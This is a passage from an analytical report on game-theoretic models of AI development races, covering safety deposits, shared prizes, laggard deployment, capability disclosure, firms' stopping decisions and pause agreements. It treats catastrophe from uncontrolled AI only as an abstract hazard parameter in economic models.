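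No one could collect a debt after human extinction, so Tan suggests that developers place a deposit with an independent custodian before deploying, and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The equations instead describe a payment due only when the system is misaligned. If forfeiture is certain, the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, which in the example is 20 instead of 200. This would make the scheme much more practical than the paper implies, though a deposit of 20 is still twenty times the cost of deploying.

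The other proposal is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause. As the follower's share S approaches one half, a state gains less and less by going first. The share that brings competitors to the planner's threshold is

(1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

or 47.6 percent at a π of 0.9. At that share the survival threshold is also 23.3, so the suicide region disappears. Smaller shares do surprisingly little. A share of 25 percent raises the preemption threshold only to 2.2, and one of 40 percent raises it to 5.6. At exactly 50 percent, neither state ever wants to lead, however safe its system is, because the follower gets as much without paying to deploy. Tan would rather err in that direction, since people can recover from a delay but not from extinction.

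Some sharing might happen without a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that solving alignment would leave other catastrophic risks, such as misuse. A winner that wanted to avoid those catastrophes would have to limit how it used its system, so the race would be less winner-takes-all than it looks. This is a reason to doubt that S is zero, though it hardly suggests a share near one half.

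Both proposals need an enforcer. Kapelko objects that no global authority could enforce them, and proposes a voluntary broker instead. The broker would help AI laboratories share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the proceeds on alignment research, which raises λ. Since the deals would speed up the race, the fee has to fund enough research to offset the extra danger. The scheme also backfires if the research it pays for makes systems more capable faster than it makes them safer. Kapelko proves that the suicide region eventually closes if the research avoids this problem, but that is a demanding condition.

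### When a state that is behind deploys first

Tan's two states are equally advanced, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, allows one to be ahead and assumes that states learn to make a technology safer over time. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, visible to both, and may move up a level in each period. It can deploy the most capable version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most capable version is more likely to cause a disaster until the state reaches level 3, when it can deploy the technology safely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and if there is a disaster both states get −1.

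Two equal states at level 2 may do better to wait. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing and an expected payoff of −e/2. If one deploys a weaker version early, it may win the race, cause a disaster or fail. Going early is a mistake if the chance that it ends the race, multiplied by e, is no more than twice the chance of disaster. Suppose an early attempt has a 20 percent chance of ending the race, including a 1 percent chance of disaster. Both states then wait for full mastery if e is 0.1 or less. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, they wait at any e up to 0.5, as long as the more capable version is too risky to be worth deploying early. The states hold back for fear of disaster because waiting leads to a safe technology that either might deploy first.

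A state that has fallen behind has less to gain from patience. An example that leaves out most of the model shows why. Suppose the leader is certain to win safely next year, and the laggard can deploy a system today that it doesn't know how to make safe. Deploying it has a 15 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 75 percent chance of doing nothing. If e is 0.3, the laggard expects −0.3 from waiting and −0.325 from deploying, so it waits. If e is 0.5, it expects −0.5 from waiting and −0.475 from deploying, so it deploys. The two options are equal when e is 0.4. If the system had only a 5 percent chance of winning, the laggard would deploy it only if e were above 0.67.

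*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the same pattern in its full model. A laggard deploys a technology it has not learned to make safe when it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough behind to have a real chance of winning. If it is only moderately hostile, or if its technology is too weak, it holds back unless it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are level have little reason to risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see cutting the corner as the only way to win.

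A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A hostile laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. But if the laggard was previously too weak or too friendly to risk deploying early, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because its technology is now worth that risk.

The laggard in this model knows the risk and takes it because defeat looks worse, not because it is overconfident. The leader knows this and may deploy a riskier version of its own technology to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This resembles the saviour premium, except that here the leader is right to think its rival's deployment would be less safe. Stafford and colleagues also examine risks that fall mainly on the state that deploys, as when the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World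 War led to more than 15,000 deaths in accidents at home. In such cases the leader has no reason to prevent the laggard's accident, but both states are still tempted to cut corners on safety to win the prize.

Other countries could make such a race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of recommending either, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, less enmity never raises the lowest risk of disaster the two states can achieve. Greater openness about technology can lower the risk by letting a reckless laggard catch up and become more careful, but it can also raise it by giving a good enough system to gamble with to a state that had no hope of winning.

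## What teams do when they know each other's capabilities

In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Two teams with an enmity (e) of 1 and a capability spread (μ) of 2 then take full precautions, and their race never ends in disaster. The same race ends in disaster 33 percent of the time if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent of the time if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues write that "we'd be better off not knowing" and call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true knowledge.

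The result depends on two assumptions, that the team with the higher score always wins and that control is impossible without precautions.

### Private information

With private information, a team knows its own capability, x, and can choose its precautions based on it. Suppose each team's precautions, s, are proportional to its capability, so that s = bx for some number b. More capable teams then have higher scores. For two teams, we can find b by comparing what a team gains and loses when it cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε.

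1. A team with capability x wins if its rival is weaker, which has a probability of x/μ.
2. The cut raises the team's score by ε. Each extra unit of capability raises a rival's score by only 1 − b, so the team now beats rivals up to ε/(1 − b) stronger than itself. The chance that its rival is in that range is ε/((1 − b)μ).
3. Winning instead of losing is worth e × bx, so the expected gain is ε × ebx/((1 − b)μ).
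4. The team might have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, so the expected cost is ε × x/μ.
5. When gain and cost are equal, x and μ cancel. This leaves eb/(1 − b) = 1, or b = 1/(1 + e).

With n teams, the same steps give

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1.

In the example, a team's level of precautions, s, is half its capability, x. The strongest possible team takes full precautions, a team of average capability takes half of them, and the weakest takes none. A weak team has little to lose by skipping precautions, because they matter only if it wins, and it probably won't. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut their own precautions to stay ahead, and so do the teams above them. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its precautions average two thirds of the full level and one race in three ends in disaster.

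More competitors can make this version of the race safer, because a careless team wins only if all the others are weak too. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

### Public information

With public information, everyone knows how far the strongest team is ahead. Call its lead in capability Δ and its precautions s. The second team can overtake by taking slightly less than s − Δ, and would then control its AI with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precautions of

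s = Δ/e

again up to 1, because this is the most care it can take without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

When e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 takes precautions of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. A leader with a lead of 1 or more can take full precautions. In the example, the lead is below 0.2 in 19 percent of races and at least 1 in 25 percent. Averaging the chance of disaster over all possible leads gives the 42 percent.

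Two equally strong teams would each be careful if they knew only their own capability, but not if they also knew each other's. Private information leads to a dangerous race only when both teams are weak, while public information does so whenever they are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the probability of disaster is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. Private information can be the more dangerous of the two when capability and enmity both matter less. With μ and e both at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information.

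### How luck changes the value of disclosure

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the race, which allows for luck, a state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the gap in performance (capability minus precautions), exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and 98 percent if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is the next version of an old one.

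They find that telling states about each other's capabilities has two opposed effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. Which effect is larger depends on m. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They also prove that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

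The switch comes from the close races. Suppose two states know they are equally capable. If one of them cuts its precautions, s, by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and a win is worth es more than a defeat. The lost safety lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. In equilibrium this gain and loss balance, so both states choose s = 2/(em). With e = 1, that is 0.1 when m = 20 and 0.4 when m = 5. The table also gives results from the same model for unequal states, with e = 1.

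| Leader's lead in capability | Disaster if the higher score always wins | Disaster if m is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47% |
| 1 | 0% | 17% |

Luck makes the closest race much safer, because a small cut in precautions no longer decides who wins, but it makes an uneven race more dangerous. With a lead of 1, the leader takes almost full precautions, but the laggard takes only a quarter of them and still wins one time in five. Close races are the most common when capabilities are random, so luck makes races with public information a good deal safer on average. States with private information respond less to luck because they were already unsure of the gap, and a little luck adds little to that uncertainty.

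Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose their capabilities while a technology is new, and that secrecy is safer near the end of a race. They also warn against hype, because a state that wrongly believes progress is rapid and certain will act as if m were high and cut its precautions for an advantage that doesn't exist.

The advice to keep secrets late in a race has weaker support than the advice to disclose early. With a μ of 1.44 and an e of 0.9, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave out luck, give a 49 percent probability of disaster whether information is private or public. So in this example secrecy helps when m is moderately high, but the advantage vanishes again as luck disappears.

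### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with four Cold War cases, which they sort by what the laggard knew and how far it was, or thought it was, behind a capable leader.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile race: high risk |
| **Public information** | The space race: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

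In October 1957, at the start of the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up a race they seemed to have lost. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force was privately estimating that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The Americans hurried to build their own. In 1961, when they had 40, they learned that the Soviets had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States behaved like a weak state with private information, and that honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

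Their own figures make this doubtful. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built over 95 percent of them after learning that it was ahead, whereas in the model a state that discovers a large lead can relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues also set out to distinguish races for a new technology from arms races like this one, in which a state builds many copies of a missile. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how carefully anyone built them.

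The space race fits better. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and anyone could verify it. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but now he did, and after a failed attempt in December the United States reached orbit in January 1958. The gap was public and narrow, and the country that was behind did hurry. However, a failed satellite launch harms the country that launches it, whereas a disaster in the model harms everyone. The case is also hard to classify because the rocket that carried Sputnik was an intercontinental missile, so the launch that revealed a small gap in satellites also gave the Americans good reason to fear a large one in missiles.

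South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Its rivals didn't respond because they didn't know they were behind. This supports the point that a lead can't provoke rivals who don't know about it. It is weak evidence about two close competitors, since South Africa was hiding the programme mainly from the superpowers, which were decades ahead.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed not to seek them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries know they are so far behind that racing would be futile, and that North Korea raced anyway because of high enmity. But being behind can't be the whole explanation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology-sharing agreements, reports that about 40 countries are able to develop nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so. Stafford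 and Trager give more weight to what the other countries received in return for forgoing weapons, chiefly help with civilian nuclear power and allies' protection.

None of the four cases measures precautions, and in each, something other than information could explain what happened. They are useful illustrations of the two effects, but they provide very little evidence for or against the model's distinctive claim about when one effect outweighs the other.

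### How belief in control changes the answer

Everything so far assumes that default control (f) is zero. The following illustration was worked out for this report and is not a published result. It returns to the original example, with two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 and a certain winner. Attainable control (k) is 1, and the chance of control is q = f + (1 − f)s. Both teams have the same f and are right about it.

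With no information, q is the larger of 1 − f and f. With public information, the laggard would now overtake whenever it could, because winning without precautions is still worth f. But if the leader takes precautions of s, the laggard gains only s points of speed on it by dropping all of its own, so the leader can't lose as long as its precautions don't exceed its lead. The leader therefore takes precautions equal to its lead, Δ, up to a maximum of 1, whatever f is.

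With private information, the balance between gain and cost becomes q = (1 − f)x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which precautions rise with capability. Teams with a capability below f/(1 − f) take no precautions. Above that, the solution is

q = (1 − f)x/2 + f²/(2(1 − f)x)

The table shows the resulting probability of disaster.

| Default control (f) | No information | Private information | Public information |
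|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 8% |

The order in the third row is the reverse of the order in the first. Public information becomes safer than private information once f exceeds about 0.08, and safer than no information once f exceeds about 0.29.

Default control makes winning valuable even for a team that takes no precautions. If teams don't know how their capabilities compare, any precaution could make a team lose the race, and at an f of 0.5 they take none. A leader that knows the size of its lead can take precautions up to that size and still be sure of winning. If it is 0.6 ahead, it has no reason to take precautions of less than 0.6.

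The switching point falls to 0.14 if μ is 1, and rises to 0.59 if μ stays at 2 and e is 0.5. Because of luck, the leader is also no longer guaranteed to win when it takes precautions equal to its lead. When m is 5 and f is 0.5, the probability of disaster is 35 percent with public information and 42 percent without information. The order is the same as in the table, but the gap is much smaller.

Doubt about attainable control has less effect. When f is 0, k cancels out of the teams' precautions in all three cases, as it did when teams had no information. Teams that lose faith in their best safety methods therefore don't take more care, even when they know more about each other.

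The columns differ more when teams are wrong, for example when they believe the values of f listed here but control without precautions is in fact impossible.

| Believed default control (f) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 55% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 42% |

The last column doesn't change, because the leader's precautions depend only on its lead. Overconfidence doesn't add risk there, even if only one team is overconfident. By contrast, when teams had no information, one confident team was enough to make disaster likely.

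This protection depends partly on setting enmity at its maximum. With less enmity, a leader that believes f is zero can take more care than its lead would allow, since its rival is readier to accept defeat. For example, if enmity (e) is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader takes precautions of 0.8. If both teams believe f is 0.2, its precautions fall to 0.55, and if they believe f is about 0.29 or higher, its precautions are 0.4. Confidence can therefore make the leader less careful, but it doesn't reduce precautions below the size of the lead.

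The value of knowing a rival's capabilities depends on whether both teams believe they could control an AI system built without precautions. If they think it would certainly escape them, they stay careful when they don't know each other's capabilities. If they think it would probably obey, they are reckless without that knowledge, and whichever team is ahead becomes more cautious with it. Developers who expect commercial pressure to produce obedient systems anyway are closer to the second case.

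### Espionage, secrecy and published results

No government can choose the first column, because a developer can't forget its own capability, although it may be unsure of it. The practical choice is between private and public information. In the illustration, public information is safer unless default control is very low.

Espionage only partly resembles public information. A successful spy informs only one side, and neither of these models covers a race in which only one side knows both capabilities. Spies also steal technology, which can change the gap between the teams as well as what they know about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

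The case for gathering intelligence on rivals is strongest when a developer overestimates how close they are. Suppose f is 0, e is 1 and a leader is 0.8 ahead but thinks its lead is only 0.1. It takes precautions of 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 90 percent, instead of the 20 percent it would be if the leader knew its true lead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes this argument about a possible government project to build AGI. It recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. It therefore recommends that a central AGI project spend heavily on finding out how far China has got, and argues that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

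Some of this information is already public. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly less capable than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. But in the same month, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.

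These estimates measure different things, and none of them measures Δ, which in the formal models is the lead relative to the time a developer would save by dropping its precautions. If dropping them all would save the laggard four months, a leader that is eight months ahead can take full precautions. If it would save sixteen months, the same lead gives a Δ of only 0.5. Nobody publishes figures for how much time this would save. The tests also cover AI models that developers have released, while a race may depend on the ones they are still using internally.

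Publishing a capability can change the race. A developer with a large lead might announce it to discourage rivals, and one with a small lead might keep quiet. But if everyone expects this, rivals can infer from a developer's silence that its lead is small.

The incentive is the opposite in Ding's model of safety warnings, where the most advanced laboratories have the most reason to keep quiet. That model assumes that a laboratory's lead is small enough for its rival to close. If the lead were too large, news of progress would discourage the rival. Disclosure can therefore either spur or discourage a rival, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. As a recent example of rivals responding to news of progress, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

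A laboratory that finds a danger can sometimes tell the people who need to defend against it without telling its rivals. In Ding's numerical example, a rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings. Advanced laboratories report only 18 percent of the dangers they find, and less advanced ones report 28 percent. Ding then adds a confidential channel that gives people two thirds as much protection as a public warning. The rival now speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and both kinds of laboratory report nearly a third of the dangers they find. The reduction in the probability of an accident is more than six times as large, though it is still only 0.16 percentage points. The percentages depend on inputs Ding chose, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests separating the disclosure of dangers from the disclosure of capabilities, since people can patch a vulnerability without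 learning how advanced the laboratory that found it is.

### Trust and treaties

Both race models compare outcomes when states choose their precautions once, without any agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could have different effects if states could respond to each other over time. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This qualification is more serious than its place in a footnote suggests, because an agreement could allow both teams to take full precautions, and the disaster figures for competing teams would then no longer apply.

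In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show how secrecy can undermine such an agreement. Two firms agree to advance no faster than safety research does, but each can see the other's models only after a delay. A firm that cheats advances at full speed until its rival finds out. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and its rival can't undo that lead by racing afterwards. When the danger is moderate, the agreement holds only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could shorten the delay by letting independent evaluators monitor their internal models.

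Without an agreement, disclosure may show two close competitors that either could win the race with a small cut in precautions. When they have an agreement, the same disclosure lets each see that the other is complying, and makes cheating less profitable.

Knowing the size of the gap also helps show which agreements are possible. Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind can't threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to share.

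Paying the laggard in money has a similar problem. The leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

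## When developers stop as the danger grows

An AI company can decide whether to stop each time it builds a new system, and the danger may be greater each time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that start at the same technology level and advance at the same speed, each until it stops for good. A firm's technology level, t, is the time it has spent developing. The firm earns a flow of profit that rises with its own level and falls with its rival's.

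While either firm is advancing, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ that depends on the level of the more advanced firm, called the frontier. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. If both firms stop before one occurs, the danger ends and they keep earning from the systems they have built.

### Profit against hazard

Suppose a firm's rival has stopped, and the firm is considering whether to develop for a little longer.

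1. Its profit would grow by some proportion and stay higher afterwards.
2. With a probability of λ times the extra time, a disaster would wipe out all its future profit.
3. The gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profit, so the firm only has to compare the fractions. Neither the amount of money nor the firm's patience matters.

If π is the firm's profit, it should therefore stop as soon as

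d log π/dt ≤ λ(t)

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from further development. A firm that expects further development to raise its profit by 8 percent a year continues if the hazard is 5 percent a year and stops if it is 10 percent.

When both firms are active, the gain can also depend on how advanced the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never makes a further step less worthwhile in proportional terms. They then prove that, if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the final frontier is at least as far as a monopolist would go, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced from its starting point. The frontier is at most as far as a firm level with its rival would go if it always expected the rival to stay where it was.

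The upper limit holds because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. The rival would see that the firm had really stopped and would have no reason to go on. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping. A firm would not gain by going on even if its rival had stopped, and it would do worse if the rival also advanced. This is why fear of disaster restrains the firms here, although the loss from a disaster cancels out when a rival will deploy regardless.

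The last firm still developing sets the lower limit. Its rival is at least as advanced as the monopolist's rival, so the firm gains at least as much from another step and goes at least as far as the monopolist. The firms also won't both stop at the same moment before the point where the monopolist would stop, since each would do better to continue alone.

The two limits can be far apart. In one example where firms compete for market share, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with one set of their parameters, give a stopping point of t = 1.9 for the monopolist, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by then, and an upper limit of t = 3.5, with a 78 percent chance. The monopolist stops sooner because it already has most of the market and would gain little more from another step.

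### Misjudging the danger

This example, which is ours and unpublished, shows what happens when the firms are wrong about the hazard. The proportional gain from development is 0.3/(1 + t) a year, which shrinks as the technology advances, while the true hazard grows as 0.05 + 0.01t. The two limits are the same because the gain doesn't depend on the rival's level.

| Hazard the firms believe in | Where they stop | Chance of disaster they expect | True chance of disaster |
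|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true hazard | t = 1.4 | 14% | 7% |
| The true hazard | t = 2.8 | 17% | 17% |
| Half the true hazard | t = 5 | 17% | 31% |
| No hazard | Never | 0% | 100% |

Firms that believe the hazard is half its true level continue almost twice as long as firms that judge it correctly, and disaster becomes almost twice as likely. Yet both pairs of firms expect about the same total risk, because the optimistic firms' longer race offsets their lower estimate of the hazard. Each pair would put its chance of getting through the race without disaster, the closest equivalent to q in this model, at 83 percent.

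A firm that judges the danger correctly can't rule out a disaster by stopping alone. If it stops at t = 2.8 and its rival believes the hazard is half its true size, the rival continues to t = 5 and the chance of disaster is still 31 percent.

Even well-informed firms go further than they would like. If each step by a rival lowers a firm's profit by a third as much as the firm's own step raises it, the two firms would do best to stop together at t = 1.9, with an 11 percent chance of disaster. The firms also count only their own lost profits. A firm that gave a disaster twice the weight of those lost profits would act as if the hazard were double and stop at t = 1.4.

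### When nobody notices a stop

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the rival keeps racing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, each firm may race forever because it expects the other to do the same, and disaster is then certain.

They calculate the critical delay for firms whose profit grows at a rate α with their own progress and shrinks at a rate β with their rival's. The hazard is constant and higher than α, so with instant news both would stop immediately. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profit, endless racing is an equilibrium when the average delay is at least

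(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With the values in the paper's figures (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1 a year), the critical delay is 15 years. Disaster would strike after an average of one year of racing, so if a firm stopped, the chance of its rival noticing before disaster would be only one in 16. The firm would still stop if the delay were slightly shorter than 15 years, because safe profits are worth more than eight times as much to it as an endless race. Slow detection is a greater problem when firms are impatient and the danger is moderate. If r is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the critical delay is only 1.4 years.

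If news takes longer than the critical delay to arrive, both firms may still stop. If it arrives sooner, every race in this example ends, but each firm would rather stop second, with a small lead, so both may hold out for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### A rival who may never stop

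A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after noticing that the firm had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm has some probability of being a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being an ordinary firm, which would stop if it knew the other had.

Two ordinary firms can end the race by stopping together on a date both expect, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. How much trust each option needs depends on the delay. Take the impatient firms from the last example and an average delay of one year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three zones:

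- If trust is below 78 percent, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain.
- Between 78 and 81 percent, ordinary firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever, because neither is willing to stop first.
- Above 81 percent, stopping first is better than racing forever, which limits how often ordinary firms can fail to stop. At 90 percent trust, the chance that two of them race forever is at most 23 percent, and at 95 percent it is at most 5 percent.

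Faster detection reduces the trust that a firm needs to stop first, since its rival follows sooner. But it increases the trust that firms need to stop together, because each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What happens at 75% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | No amount is enough | Stopping together and endless racing are both possible |
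| 1 year | 78% | 81% | Nobody stops |
| 6 months | 85% | 58% | Two ordinary firms race forever at most 21% of the time |

At 75 percent trust, a firm sees a 25 percent chance that its rival will never stop. Stopping beside such a rival costs the firm 0.44 years of current profit compared with racing on, so the expected cost is 0.11. If the rival is an ordinary one that stops on the agreed date, stopping at once is better than waiting for proof, because waiting prolongs the danger. The advantage is 0.18 if proof takes two years and 0.125 if it takes one, which the 75 percent chance of an ordinary rival reduces to 0.14 and 0.09. The firm therefore stops on the agreed date if proof takes two years, since 0.14 is more than 0.11, but waits if proof takes one year, since 0.09 is less. Its rival reasons in the same way, so in the one-year case neither stops.

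With a delay of six months and an ordinary rival, stopping first is worth 0.32 more to a firm than racing endlessly. Allowing for the chance that the rival isn't ordinary reduces this gain to 0.24, which still exceeds the expected loss of 0.11, so the firm is willing to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh's example of the reversal assumes much lower trust, with a probability of about 8 percent (odds of 0.09) that the rival is ordinary. Stopping together becomes impossible once the average delay falls below 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.6 years. But at that level of trust, both firms are ordinary in fewer than one race in a hundred, so disaster is nearly certain however fast the news arrives. The effect matters more in the table, where both firms are ordinary in 56 percent of races.

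### Confidence that looks like madness

Fudenberg and Koh call the firm that never stops "crazy", but a rational firm certain of control would behave the same way. It would estimate λ at zero, so any growth in profit would justify continuing. This interpretation is not part of their model, in which every ordinary firm knows the true hazard.

A firm needn't be certain that it can control its AI to keep going after its rival stops. In the example with impatient firms, profit grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and the true hazard is 0.6, but a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.45 would continue.

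On this reading, trust is partly a belief about whether the rival thinks it can control the danger. A company that publicly claims to have the danger under control gives worried competitors a reason not to stop, even if they think the claim is wrong. But an overconfident company, unlike a truly crazy one, can change its mind. If both companies see evidence of danger, and each knows the other has seen it, they could therefore become more cautious and more willing to trust each other.

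### Danger that remains after stopping

So far the danger has come from building new systems and has ended when the building ended. A system that could escape its owner's control may instead remain dangerous for as long as anyone runs it. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at the highest level the firms have reached. The rule for stopping becomes

d log π/dt ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is how fast the hazard grows as the technology advances. A firm now bears the existing hazard whether it stops or not, so going on costs it only the increase. If the hazard is severe but constant, λ′ is zero and danger gives the firm no reason to stop.

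A higher hazard can prolong the race if the danger persists after firms stop. In the example of misjudged danger, suppose r is 0.1 and the hazard rate is higher by 0.1 a year at every level of technology. If stopping ends the danger, firms that know about the increase stop at t = 0.9 instead of 2.8, but if the danger persists, a firm facing a frozen rival goes on to t = 9.3 instead of 5. It continues longer because a firm that expects disaster soon has little future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

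A developer that thinks its next system may escape control has a reason to stop. It has less reason if it thinks its existing systems are already likely to cause a disaster, unless stopping would give it time to make them safe.

Root's game between the United States and China also includes risks that build up over time from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation, whereas decisive new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. Fudenberg and Koh's extension suggests, however, that accumulated risk is a reason for restraint if restraint keeps the risk from growing or helps reduce it, but that a country expecting the same high risk either way has little to gain by holding back.

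Safety research can make waiting worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes both the danger of having a system and the danger of training a stronger one, and lets research reduce both. Its calibration assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If research added nothing to safety, the common rule would not slow the laboratories down, because delay would only lengthen their exposure to the danger.

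A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, such an accord can lower the risk through better safety work but doesn't slow the race.

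### Pauses that can end

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume development after a pause, as real companies can. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily with research. Firms can therefore keep pace with the threshold instead of stopping altogether.

If the hazard above the threshold is constant, firms' choices depend on how it compares with two growth rates. Let v be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − v)(α − β) to the growth rate of firms' profits, and they race if the hazard is lower than this. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − v)α. If the hazard is higher than that, a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival were certain to race, because it can stay safe until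 the rival catches up. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

When α = 2 and β = 1, the two values are 0.5 and 1 if safety research runs at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it runs at nine tenths. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower hazards because firms gain less by getting ahead of it. In the middle range, a very small private loss can keep the race going. In one example where the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the leader races because slowing down alone until its rival catches up would reduce its expected payoff by 1.5 percent.

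A pause between countries may become harder to keep as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause in which both sides stop advancing AI but their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could reach the frontier. In the paper's example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond.

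The agreement is worth keeping only while that monitoring costs each country no more than the country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this holds until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China.

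## How people behave in experimental races and what developers say about control

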